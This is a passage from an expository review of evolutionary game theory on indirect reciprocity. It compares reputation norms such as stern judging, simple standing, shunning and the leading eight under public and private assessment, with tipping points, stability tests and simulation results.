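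The most important recipient verdict is on a bad person whom a good donor has just refused to help. Under a forgiving norm he becomes good after the refusal, while under an unforgiving norm he stays bad and has to help someone before he can recover.

Forgiveness repairs the damage from errors sooner, but defectors benefit from it too. An always-defect player becomes bad when observers judge her as a donor and good again when they judge her as a recipient who was refused help. She is good a fraction 1 − q of the time, so she earns (1 − q)b, while residents earn b − c. Residents do better only if b/c is above 1/q. For example, if q is one half, b = 1.8 and c = 1, the defector earns 0.9 and residents earn 0.8. Under an unforgiving norm, b needs to be only slightly larger than c for residents to do better.

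With q at one half and assessment errors of 1 percent as the only mistakes, the approximations of Glaubitz and Fu give:

| Norm | Cooperation | b/c must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving | 99% | about 2 |
| Unforgiving | 98% | about 1 |

At b/c = 5, the forgiving and unforgiving norms are both stable, and the forgiving norm is more cooperative. At b/c = 1.5, only the unforgiving norm is stable. Unforgiving norms also withstand larger groups of defectors. Which norm is better therefore depends on the population, and someone who did not know b/c would have to decide how much cooperation to give up for protection against defectors.

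Glaubitz and Fu also tested a kind of robustness that the ESS test leaves out. They divided the population into groups that share opinions internally and differ slightly in q, and worked out whether groups with higher or lower q earn more. The answer depends on how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. If she stays good, q settles at an intermediate value from any starting point, and cooperation can continue if b/c is high enough. If she becomes bad, q also has a stable intermediate value, but it falls towards zero if it starts below a threshold. People then judge each other almost entirely by what others do to them, and defectors take over.

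Stern judging has a larger margin over ALLC because it is strict towards people who help those with bad reputations. When the weight on recipients' treatment can evolve, the same strictness puts cooperation at risk.

### Ranking 128 norms for groups of three

The clearest ranking by robustness comes from *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a game played in groups of three. Each player decides whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor R, and the three share it equally whether or not they paid. R plays a similar role to b/c in the donation game, because cooperation produces little surplus when R is close to 1. Reputations are public, and both actions and verdicts can depend on a player's own reputation and on how many of her two partners are good.

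Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule. With R = 2 and every error rate at 2 percent, 656 cooperative combinations were stable, and 128 of these earned more than 91 percent of the highest possible payoff. In all 128, players help when both partners are good, and good players refuse when exactly one partner is bad. The verdicts support this behaviour. Helping two good partners makes anyone good, refusing them makes anyone bad, and a good player who refuses when exactly one partner is bad stays good. The other seven verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 assessment rules, each with one stable cooperative action rule.

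To a first approximation, errors reduce cooperation equally in all 128, but some are better at keeping out ALLD. Wei and colleagues sorted them into four groups by the value R must exceed for them to be stable. With error rates of 2 percent, the four values are roughly 1.09, 1.07, 1.04 and 1.01. At R = 1.1 all 128 are stable, but at R = 1.02 only the 24 in the most robust group are.

This ranking is more useful than the ones above because choosing a more robust norm barely reduces cooperation. If the gains from cooperation might be very small, it makes sense to choose from the most robust group. But when R is 1.5, all 128 norms pass, and we can't tell from their order which would earn its followers more.

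Resistance to ALLD also doesn't guarantee resistance to a collapse of reputations. Under the leading eight, a population returns to the same share of good players however many start out bad. In the three-player game, under 12 of the 128 combinations, the population can instead settle in a state where almost everyone is bad. This happens if the share of good players falls below a tipping point, because bad players then rarely meet the partners they need to regain a good reputation, or have no way to regain one at all. None of the 12 is in the group least resistant to ALLD, and some are in the most resistant group.

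This danger arises only when observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones. In one set of norms that Wei and colleagues examined closely, it appeared only when the ratio was more than about 20 to 1. Even then, the invasion test would not detect it, because Wei and colleagues apply the test at the resting point with the most good players, and a rare mutant cannot push the population away from that point.

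### What stability can still rank

Even so, the test can rule out almost all norms. In *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, Murase, Kim and Baek (2021) added a third reputation, "neutral", and used a supercomputer to check more than 33 billion distinct norms. To pass, a norm had to keep cooperation at 99 percent or higher with error rates of 0.1 percent, and be stable at every ratio of b to c that they tried between 1.1 and 10. Only about one norm in 16,000 passed, but that still left 2,067,861 norms.

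Many norms pass the test partly because norms can differ in situations that almost never occur. Murase and colleagues point out that this is also true of the leading eight. If 1 percent of people are bad, two bad players meet in about one encounter in 10,000. The rules for how a bad donor should act in that encounter, and how observers should judge her, have almost no effect on anyone's payoff, so they hardly affect cooperation or stability. Norms can also differ in how observers should judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, which discriminators never do intentionally.

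Additional criteria can rank some of the norms that pass the stability test. In the table of four norms, stern judging equals simple standing on cooperation, the threshold for resisting defectors and the margin over them, and beats it on the margin over ALLC and the average loss to mutants, so we can prefer stern judging without weighing these criteria against each other. Choosing between stern judging and shunning does require weighing them, because shunning has less cooperation but a larger margin over ALLC. Most people would put cooperation first and reject shunning, but that is a judgement about what norms are for, which the ESS conditions don't provide.

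The result is a partial order, in which only some pairs of norms can be ranked. The ranking can also change with the criteria. Stern judging loses its clear lead over simple standing if the evolution of q is added, because strict norms like stern judging are risky on that criterion. Yamamoto and colleagues remarked that stability analysis had not shown which norms are superior. That is slightly too strong, since some pairs can be ranked, but they are right about the larger question, because no norm comes first on every criterion.

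### One public rule at a time

Even a complete list of margins would compare norms only indirectly, because each margin measures how a mutant does against residents under a single assessment rule. The figures 0.01 and 0.059 are for an unconditional helper in a simple-standing population and a stern-judging population, respectively, and don't show what happens when followers of the two norms live together.

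Public models cannot show which norm is best because everyone in them uses the same fixed assessment rule. Mutants differ from residents only in their action rules, as in the test of Glynatsi and colleagues.

Suppose Anna believes in simple standing but lives among people who follow stern judging. Carla helps Ben, who has a bad reputation. Anna thinks Carla is still good, but the public verdict is that Carla is bad. In a public model every donor acts on the public verdict, so Anna refuses to help Carla, as her neighbours do. Because she treats everyone as they do, she gets the same reputation and payoff, and selection cannot favour or oppose her belief. The same would be true if half the population shared it, unless the model specified how disagreements change the public verdict.

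Assessment rules can compete only if people who use different rules hold different opinions of the same person and act on those opinions. Glaubitz and Fu partly allow this. Each group in their model has its own opinions, but the groups differ only in how often they judge donors rather than recipients. Glynatsi and colleagues leave populations with several norms to future work. A model can show whether simple standing or stern judging does better in a mixed population only if it lets Anna help Carla while her neighbours refuse.

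## Why does stability not explain how cooperation begins?

All these comparisons start with a population that already follows the norm in question. But always-defect (ALLD) passes the same test under every assessment rule, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps. With b = 5 and c = 1, a population that uses stern judging therefore has at least two stable equilibria, one where people help each other 99 percent of the time and one where they never do. The ESS conditions hold at both, so we can't use them to predict which one a population will reach.

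Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, state that when reputations are public, a population of defectors "can never be invaded". This is true only for small groups of mutants, and we can calculate how many discriminators are needed to invade.

### The tipping point

Suppose a share x of the population are discriminators and everyone else always defects. Reputations are public, and observers assign the wrong one with probability μ. Let h(x) be the share of people with a good reputation once reputations have settled. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that reputations settle at a single level under all four second-order norms discussed here.

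As before, discriminators and defectors act differently only when they meet a good recipient, which happens in a share h(x) of their turns as donors. The discriminator then pays c and raises her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. In a population of discriminators a good reputation is worth b, but here only a share x of donors pay attention to it, so it is worth xb. For one turn as recipient and one as donor, her advantage over a defector is

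h(x) × [x × b(1 − 2μ) − c]

This is zero at the tipping point

x* = c / [b(1 − 2μ)]

With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, x* is about 0.204. If discriminators make up less than this share of the population, they earn less than defectors and die out. Above it, they earn more and spread until everyone is a discriminator. The tipping point is higher when cooperation brings a smaller benefit. With b = 1.5, discriminators would need to make up 68 percent of the population before they could spread.

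The tipping point is the same under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning, because these norms assign the same reputations to donors who meet good recipients. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* shows more generally that no second-order norm has a tipping point below c/b. Choosing a better norm from among the sixteen second-order norms therefore can't help a handful of discriminators take over a large population.

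### What the first discriminators lose

Norms with the same tipping point can differ in how hard it is to reach, because h(x) multiplies the whole expression. Suppose Anna is the only discriminator among defectors. Under simple standing or stern judging, a defector becomes bad by refusing to help a good recipient and good by refusing to help a bad one. These changes balance when half the people are good. Anna therefore helps half the people she meets, none of whom will help anyone, and loses an average of c/2 per turn as a donor.

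Under shunning or image scoring, a donor who refuses to help is always assigned a bad reputation, so only a share μ of the defectors have a good one, by mistake. Anna therefore helps one person in a hundred and loses cμ on average.

| Share of discriminators | Good people, simple standing and stern judging | Discriminators' advantage | Good people, shunning and image scoring | Discriminators' advantage |
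|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0% | 50% | −0.50 | 1% | −0.010 |
| 10% | 53% | −0.27 | 1.1% | −0.006 |
| 20.4% | 56% | 0 | 1.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 66% | 0.96 | 2% | 0.028 |
| near 100% | 99% | 3.86 | 50% | 1.95 |

The discriminators' total disadvantage from x = 0 to the tipping point (the area under the curve) is about 0.053 for simple standing and stern judging and 0.0011 for shunning and image scoring. This total matters only in a finite population, where discriminators can sometimes get past the tipping point by chance. That is much less likely when the total is large.

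Under the copying rule described earlier, if defectors earn d more than discriminators, the number of discriminators is e^(wd) times as likely to fall by one at the next change as to rise by one. These odds multiply over successive steps. With 50 players and w = 1, the combined odds against reaching the tipping point are about 26 to 1 under simple standing and stern judging, but only 1.07 to 1 under shunning and image scoring. A lone discriminator among 49 defectors takes over the population about 0.4 percent of the time under the first two norms and 2.7 percent under the last two, compared with 2 percent for a mutation that doesn't affect payoffs.

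The gap widens quickly with population size. With 500 players, the combined odds exceed 100 billion to 1 under simple standing and stern judging but stay below 2 to 1 under shunning and image scoring. Shunning may therefore be useful as a first norm, despite its low level of cooperation. But its selection is so weak that when discriminators are half the population, they earn only 0.028 more than defectors, and a run of bad luck can undo their progress.

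A third-order norm such as staying can lower the tipping point. Under staying, good discriminators can refuse defectors without becoming bad, and defectors can't become good by refusing one another. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment* gives a tipping point of μc/[(1 − 2μ)(b − c)], which is about 0.26 percent with the numbers used here. In a group of 50, just two discriminators would earn more than the defectors.

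This depends on the model's assumption that reputations settle before anyone changes strategy. Under staying, a donor's reputation changes only when she meets a good recipient. If 1 percent of the population is good, that happens about once in a hundred turns. A discriminator who starts out bad could wait a long time for her first chance to become good, and she might give up discriminating before then.

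### The critique of "ESS methodology"

Biologists face the same problem when they use evolutionary stability to explain animal behaviour. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, accept the concept of an ESS but criticise what they call ESS methodology, in which researchers describe a situation as a game, find its ESSs and treat them as the possible outcomes of evolution. They object to the last step. To test for an ESS, a researcher checks whether a population returns to its original state after a small disturbance. This can't show how a population reaches an equilibrium from far away, or whether it will end up in a state that isn't an ESS.

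The main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to study honest signals. A child is either needy or healthy and can beg for food, but begging lowers its fitness. The parent can't see whether the child is needy and must decide whether to give up some food. If begging lowers fitness enough, a healthy child gains nothing by it. There is then an ESS in which only needy children beg and parents feed only those who do. Biologists have used this ESS to explain why costly signals are honest.

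The game also has equilibria in which children never beg and parents behave the same way towards all of them. These are not ESSs, because when no child begs, a parent who would respond to begging acts exactly like one who would ignore it, so mutants of one kind do as well as residents of the other. Yet populations can stay close to such equilibria indefinitely. Huttegger and Zollman report in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that when parent and child have conflicting interests, in some cases fewer than 20 percent of random starting populations evolved honest begging. Most ended up without communication, although honest begging was the only ESS. A model that explains why honest begging persists can thus make its origin harder to explain.

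Image scoring is a similar case in indirect reciprocity. Its only ESS is universal defection, but a population of about 20 percent discriminators and 80 percent unconditional helpers can last for some time before it collapses. With μ at 0.01, people in that mixture help each other in more than 99 percent of encounters, because most of them never refuse anyone. An analyst who looked only for ESSs would miss this state, although while it lasts it is more cooperative than a population of discriminators under shunning, which is an ESS.

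An ESS result gives some information about change as well as rest, even without a detailed model of how people learn. Under replicator dynamics, an ESS attracts every population that starts close enough to it, and the same is true for a broader class of processes in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster. Huttegger and Zollman agree that the concept is indispensable and want researchers to use it alongside models of change.

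How much the reply helps depends on where the population starts. If every mixture of discriminators and defectors were equally likely, about 80 percent of populations would start above the tipping point and become cooperative. But to ask how cooperation begins is to ask about a population that starts with almost no discriminators, and the nearest ESS to that starting point is universal defection. Maynard Smith warned that a game with more than one ESS requires attention to "change as well as constancy", and indirect reciprocity has more than one ESS under every norm that makes discriminators stable.

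### How cooperation comes undone

Cooperation can also collapse by the route described earlier, in which unconditional helpers replace discriminators and then let defectors in. According to the tipping-point formula, discriminators earn more than defectors only if they make up at least 20.4 percent of the population. This threshold is the same whether the others are defectors, unconditional helpers or both, because unconditional helpers add the same amount to a discriminator's payoff as to a defector's.

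Simple standing does little to keep unconditional helpers from replacing discriminators. With 50 players and w = 1, a lone unconditional helper takes over a population of discriminators about 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a mutation with no effect. Under stern judging, the helper takes over only about 0.2 percent of the time. Once everyone helps unconditionally, a lone defector takes over about two times in three.

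The models so far also assume that judging people costs nothing. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, some discriminators pay k per round towards the system that tracks reputations, while others use the reputations without paying. Both kinds treat everyone identically and have the same reputations, so those who don't pay always earn k more. They displace the payers under every norm, and once nobody pays, the system fails and cooperation ends.

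Even a small k can also reverse paying discriminators' advantage over unconditional helpers. Given the margins from the previous section, this happens when k is above 0.01 under simple standing or 0.059 under stern judging. The first threshold is a hundredth of the cost of helping once, and keeping track of who deserves help could plausibly cost more than that.

Sasaki and colleagues propose collecting the fee before the donation game starts. Anyone who doesn't pay gets a second kind of bad label, "nasty", and discriminators refuse to help nasty people however well they have behaved. When intended help fails with probability e and nobody makes other mistakes, a population of payers is stable under simple standing and stern judging if

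(b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e) > k

With b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.01, k can be as high as 3.9. The scheme also makes it easier for cooperation to begin, because defectors are all labelled nasty and the first payers never help them. If k is 0.3, payers outperform defectors once they make up about 7.6 percent of the population. Without the label, the threshold is about 20 percent, even when judging is free.

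But this assumes that someone has already set up an institution that collects fees and publishes the names of those who don't pay. Charging a fee also allows another kind of free rider, a discriminator who pays the fee but still helps people who didn't. When nobody makes mistakes about who has paid, these players can spread by chance, much as unconditional helpers do. Sasaki and colleagues found signs that errors in the fee stage would put these players at a disadvantage, but left the full analysis to later work.

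### The same problem in direct reciprocity

Theorists met these difficulties earlier in direct reciprocity. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It deters always-defect if the players are likely enough to meet again. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no pure strategy (one without randomness), including tit-for-tat, can be evolutionarily stable.

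Their definition is stricter than the textbook one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, it requires that if a mutant ties with the residents, the residents also do at least as well as that mutant against every third strategy. In a population playing tit-for-tat, a mutant playing tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, ties with the residents because they always cooperate with each other. Now add a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat gets stuck in alternating retaliation with them, but tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the first defection, so both sides cooperate from then on. The mutant can therefore earn more than the residents.

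Mistakes affect which strategies are stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as they do for simple standing. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make all those sequences occur, so mutants that would otherwise tie with the residents earn less. Always-defect meets this condition, so mistakes can stabilise defection as well as cooperation.

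García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, study the game when players make no mistakes. They describe "indirect invasions", in which a mutant that does as well as the residents spreads by chance and makes it possible for a third strategy to invade when it could not have done so alone. Tit-for-tat can give way to always-cooperate and then to always-defect, just as discriminators can give way to unconditional helpers and then to defectors.

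Direct reciprocity also allows a neutral path out of defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperates first, so among defectors it behaves exactly as they do and can spread by chance. Once it is common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's previous move can invade, because its opening moves set off lasting cooperation. Under public reputations, a discriminator among defectors does not behave exactly as they do. Assessment errors give a few defectors good reputations, and helping them lowers her payoff. Shunning and image scoring come closest to giving her a neutral path, since under these norms she helps only one person in a hundred.

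García and van Veelen tested their account by simulating strategies of unlimited complexity, starting from a population of defectors. Mutations could add, delete or alter parts of a strategy. The population moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection, and no strategy won permanently. They concluded that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutations generate new strategies than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

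In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak compare strategies by the smallest share of the population each needs to be stable. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, and always-defect needs the largest. Indirect reciprocity has a similar asymmetry when b is 5 and c is 1, because discriminators need about 20 percent of the population to do as well as defectors, while defectors need about 80 percent to do as well as discriminators. This is a good reason to think cooperation is the more robust of the two states, but it does not explain how discriminators first reach 20 percent.

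### Choosing among stable states by calculation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists at first hoped that evolutionary game theory would solve the equilibrium selection problem of how to choose among several equilibria of the same game. They then found that evolutionary stability raises a similar problem. Two papers published in 1993 approached it mathematically, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Peyton Young. They let mutations keep happening and studied where the population spends its time. As mutations become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in certain states, which theorists call stochastically stable.

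In the simplest version, players switch to whichever strategy currently earns more, and only mutations can carry the population past a tipping point. The stochastically stable state is the one that takes more simultaneous mutations to leave. In a group of 50 with b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, it takes 12 mutations to tip a population of defectors into discriminators and 39 to do the reverse, so the discriminator state is stochastically stable. In a large population, this holds whenever the tipping point is below one half, which requires b to be more than about 2.04 times c.

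This method gives a definite answer where the ESS conditions give none, but the wait can be extremely long. If each of the 50 players has a 1 percent chance of mutating into a discriminator in each period, 12 or more will mutate in the same period about once every 12 trillion periods. The method also gives the same answer for all four second-order norms, because it counts the mutations needed to reach the tipping point and ignores how much discriminators lose before then. Because the model has only two strategies, it also leaves out the route to cooperation through unconditional helpers.

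A version based on the copying rule can take all this into account. Suppose mutations are so rare that each mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. The population then nearly always consists of a single type, and the fixation probabilities determine how long each type lasts. With 50 players, w = 1 and mutants equally likely to be of either missing type, the results are:

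| Norm | Time with all discriminators | Time with all defectors | Average rate of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| Shunning | 99% | 1% | 49% |
| Simple standing | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Image scoring | 6% | 90% | 7% |

Unconditional helpers account for the remaining time, which is about 4 percent under image scoring and less than 1 percent under the other norms.

Simple standing is an ESS with 99 percent cooperation, yet under these assumptions its population spends four fifths of its time defecting. Discriminators find it equally hard to get started under simple standing and stern judging, so the large gap between those norms comes from how often unconditional helpers displace discriminators. Under shunning, discriminators get started more easily and last longer, but they help each other only half the time. Stern judging produces the most helping, while shunning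 is best at avoiding a population of defectors.

These figures come from calculation alone, so simulation is not the only way to go beyond an ESS test. They depend on the population size, the strength of selection, the choice of three strategies and which mutations occur. James Bergin and Barton Lipman's *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) showed that if mutation rates can differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can make any of the stable states the long-run outcome. For example, if people experiment more when nobody is helping them, a population will leave universal defection sooner than the table suggests. Predicting which state will prevail therefore requires knowing how people come to try a new way of treating others.

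## What changes when people judge each other privately and norms meet directly?

When assessment is private, two people who watch the same act can reach different verdicts and then treat the donor differently, which the public models described so far don't allow. In the earlier example, Anna follows simple standing among neighbours who follow stern judging, and Carla helps Ben, whom they all consider bad. With private opinions, Anna helps Carla when they meet, which lowers her own payoff by c, while her neighbours refuse Carla and think worse of Anna for helping. Anna's rule of judgement now affects how often she helps and how often others help her, so selection can act on it. Everyone in such a model can use the discriminator's action rule, and the rare mutant can differ only in how they judge others.

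### Who thinks what of whom

A population of 50 has 50 reputations if they are public but 2,500 if they are private, because each person then has her own opinion of everyone, including herself. Researchers write these opinions in a grid called the image matrix, where each row holds one person's opinions and each column holds everyone's opinions of one person.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) uses three people to illustrate how a mistake spreads through the grid. At first Anna, Ben and Carla all think well of each other. Ben then helps Anna, but Carla mistakenly judges him bad. When Carla next has the chance to help Ben, she refuses. Anna and Ben both think Ben is good, so they judge Carla bad. Under simple standing or stern judging, Carla thinks her refusal was justified and still considers herself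 good.

| | Opinion of Anna | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | good | good | bad |
| **Ben** | good | good | bad |
| **Carla** | good | bad | good |

One mistake has led to three bad opinions out of nine. Two of them are about Carla, who did what her norm required given what she believed.

If Anna now helps Ben, Carla judges her bad too under stern judging. Under simple standing, Carla judges Anna good, as Ben does, and everyone agrees about Anna.

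*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of 90 people in which observers misperceived 5 percent of actions. A third of the people followed L1, one of the leading eight, and the rest always helped or always defected. L1 players thought each other bad 11.6 percent of the time, more than twice the error rate, and thought defectors good 7.5 percent of the time.

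### From opinions to payoffs

Whether one norm can invade another depends on how often people think well of each other once opinions have settled. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) showed how to calculate this by tracking each person's goodness, the share of the population that thinks she is good, instead of every individual opinion. Under a second-order norm, a donor's new goodness depends only on what she did and on the recipient's goodness.

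Suppose everyone follows simple standing and the only mistakes are assessment errors, which each observer makes independently with probability μ = 0.01. A donor who helps any recipient gets a goodness of 99 percent. If she refuses a recipient whose goodness is p, then apart from errors, the people who think well of the recipient judge the donor bad and the others judge her good. Her goodness becomes 0.99 − 0.98p, so it is lower the more popular the recipient is.

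| Donor's last act | Her goodness | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone | 99% | 98.0% |
| Refused someone from the first row | 2.0% | 0.98% |
| Refused someone from the second row | 97.1% | 0.96% |
| Refused someone from the third row | 3.9% | 0.03% |

The list is infinite, but the shares soon become negligible. Each share after the first equals the share in the row above multiplied by the chance that a donor thinks a person in that row is bad. In a finite population, random variation spreads each level of goodness into a narrow bell curve.

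Average goodness is 98 percent, so residents help each other 98 percent of the time. For small μ, the figure is close to 1 − 2μ, compared with 1 − μ when reputations are public. Half of the shortfall comes from observers who misjudge people who helped, and half from donors who refuse to help someone they have misjudged and so lose nearly everyone's good opinion.

A rare mutant norm divides the image matrix into four blocks: residents' opinions of residents and of mutants, and mutants' opinions of residents and of mutants. Mutants hardly ever meet each other, so their opinions of one another don't matter. Let g be the residents' average goodness in one another's eyes, m the mutants' goodness in residents' eyes, and v the residents' goodness in mutants' eyes. Over one turn as recipient and one as donor, residents earn (b − c)g and mutants earn bm − cv. The mutant norm invades if mutants earn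 more than residents.

### Sixteen norms against one another

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki made this comparison for every pair of the 16 second-order norms. They also checked the thresholds for simple standing against simulations with 10,000 people. Only three norms can be an ESS: simple standing, shunning and ALLB, whose followers judge everyone bad. ALLB is an ESS at every b/c and every error rate. The other two are stable only within a range of b/c, and a different mutant breaks each end of the range. With assessment errors of 10 percent, the results are:

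| Norm | Stable when b/c is between | Invader below the range | Invader above the range | How often residents help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 1.92 and 4.38 | image scoring | ALLG | 82% |
| Shunning | 5.96 and 6.43 | ALLB | image scoring | 11% |
| ALLB | any values | none | none | 10% |

(Followers of ALLB help 10 percent of the time because they mistakenly judge that many people good.)

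The range for simple standing widens as errors become rarer. At μ = 0.01 the same equations give a range from about 1.06 to 26, and the b = 5 and c = 1 used throughout fall well within it. An image scorer among these residents thinks badly of people who refused for good reason, so she helps slightly less often than they do, and some of them think worse of her as a result. If b is barely above c, what she saves by helping less outweighs the help she loses. ALLG followers, who judge everyone good, help slightly more often and have a slightly better reputation, but this benefits them overall only if b is very large.

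When opinions are private, simple standing has an upper limit on b/c that it did not have when reputations were public. With public reputations, an unconditional helper had exactly the same reputation as a resident, so it gave more help without receiving more. With private opinions, residents sometimes refuse to help people whom others consider good, so someone who refuses less often can have a better reputation than the residents.

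Shunning does little for cooperation. Its followers help one another only slightly more often than followers of ALLB do. Its range is widest when the error rate is around 10 percent. At μ = 0.01 and b/c = 5, ALLB invades it.

### Why stern judging fails

Stern judging is never an ESS under private assessment, because none of its verdicts can restore agreement between observers who disagree. Under public assessment, it did at least as well as simple standing on every margin in the earlier comparison.

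Suppose μ is 0.01 again. Under stern judging, a donor who helps a recipient with goodness p gets a goodness of 0.01 + 0.98p, because only those who think well of the recipient approve. A donor who refuses gets 0.99 − 0.98p. If 90 percent of people think well of Ben, Anna's goodness becomes 89.2 percent if she helps him and 10.8 percent if she refuses. Either way, it is closer to one half than Ben's was, and the next donor who meets Anna ends up slightly closer still. Under simple standing, any act of help would return the donor's goodness to 99 percent, but no action does this under stern judging, so everyone's goodness eventually settles at one half.

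A lower error rate delays this but doesn't prevent it. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki assume that people interact long enough to reach the settled state, so if mistakes are very rare and people interact only briefly, stern judging might last longer than their result suggests.

Once opinions have settled, stern-judging residents think well of a follower of ALLB half the time, as they do of each other. She receives as much help as they do and gives almost none. With b = 5 and c = 1, residents earn 2 and she earns 2.49. Raising b doesn't remove her advantage, because it raises both payoffs equally. Three less familiar norms (GBGB, BGGB and BGBG) are indistinguishable from stern judging in this model, so they have the same flaw.

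The equations also apply when a few followers of one norm live among followers of another. The next table gives the payoffs for b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01.

| Residents | Residents earn | Rare simple-standing mutant earns | Rare stern-judging mutant earns | Rare ALLB mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 3.92 | – | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| Stern judging | 2.00 | 1.84 | – | 2.49 |
| ALLB | 0.04 | −0.45 | −0.45 | – |

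Simple standing easily resists invasion by stern judging, but it cannot invade a population that follows stern judging. In such a population, a follower of simple standing thinks well of about two thirds of the people she meets and helps all of those, while only half of the people she meets help her, so she would do better if she judged more harshly. Stern judging therefore gives way to ALLB or shunning rather than to simple standing, the more cooperative norm.

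### The leading eight and two free riders

Private opinions are harder to analyse under third-order norms, because an observer's judgement also depends on her previous opinion of the donor. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, added each person's opinion of herself to the model and solved the equations numerically. They tested each of the eight norms only against mutants that always cooperate (ALLC) or always defect (ALLD), which ignore reputations and so need no assessment rule.

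The results depend on how observers judge someone who helps a bad recipient.

| Norms | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when errors are rare | Resistance to ALLC and ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | good (L1, L3) or bad (L4, L7) | nearly complete | resist both, over a narrow range of b/c |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | resist both, over a wider range |
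| L6, L8 | bad | bad | 50% or less | ALLD always invades L6, and invades L8 unless b/c is very high |

Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, observers approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient, so they agree about the donor even when they disagree about the recipient. These norms produce so much cooperation because the disagreement doesn't spread. Under L2 and L5, the same act splits opinion about the donor, but an observer who considers the donor bad will consider her good again after she helps anyone, so disagreements eventually stop spreading. L6 (stern judging) and L8 (judging) have neither safeguard.

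Fujimoto and Ohtsuki concluded from their study of the 16 norms that moderate simplicity is the key to cooperation under private assessment. Later results point more specifically to one lenient verdict that L1, L4 and L7 share with simple standing. This verdict lets the three norms sustain nearly complete cooperation even though they use more information than stern judging does.

That verdict also makes the four norms vulnerable to ALLC, since helping bad recipients never counts against an ALLC player's good reputation. When assessment errors are rare and nobody makes any other mistake, residents have an average goodness of about 1 − 2μ. An ALLC player never refuses anyone, so she avoids half of the residents' loss of goodness and averages about 1 − μ. She receives an extra μb in help but loses an extra 2μc by helping the people whom residents refuse. She therefore does better than residents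 whenever b is more than twice c, and all four norms are stable against both free riders only when b/c is between 1 and 2.

L2 and L5 resist ALLC players at higher ratios because they sometimes assign them a bad reputation for helping bad people, but the same strictness reduces cooperation among residents. This trade-off does not appear under public assessment, where everyone agrees on who is bad and stern judging's strictness gave it a larger margin over ALLC without reducing cooperation.

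### Simulations in which the leading eight do badly

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), who first cast doubt on the leading eight under private assessment, were more pessimistic. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, they found that most of the eight fail to evolve and that the rest cannot sustain full cooperation. Schmid (2021) reprints the study with its full set of results in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*.

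The simulated populations had 50 people, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each person saw 90 percent of the interactions and misperceived 5 percent of the actions she saw. People tended to copy others who earned more, and mutations were so rare that the population nearly always followed a single strategy. Each of the eight norms competed separately with ALLC and ALLD.

- Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, the population mostly defected.
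- L8 shared the population with ALLD, and nobody cooperated.
- L1 and L7 were moderately common.
- L2 was the only norm at which the population settled.

When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of interactions that people saw, only L1, L2 and L7 persisted, and cooperation under these norms was typically below 70 percent.

The researchers also studied how a population recovers from a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. Under four of the eight norms, an error usually led to no further refusals in a large population. Under L6 and L8, it led to one more refusal on average. Populations using L2 were among the slower ones to recover, although L2 did best in the evolutionary contest.

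### Why the two results differ

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki acknowledge that their result for simple standing (L3) contradicts these simulations, and attribute the difference to the criteria the two studies used. They tested whether a norm is stable when it is common in a large population, where chance plays no part. Hilbe and colleagues calculated how often one mutant takes over a population of 50, and used this to calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy.

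A norm can easily pass the first test and fail the second. At μ = 0.01, residents who follow simple standing beat an ALLG mutant's payoff by less than 0.01, which provides almost no protection in a population of 50. Simple standing had the same weakness in the earlier calculation with public reputations.

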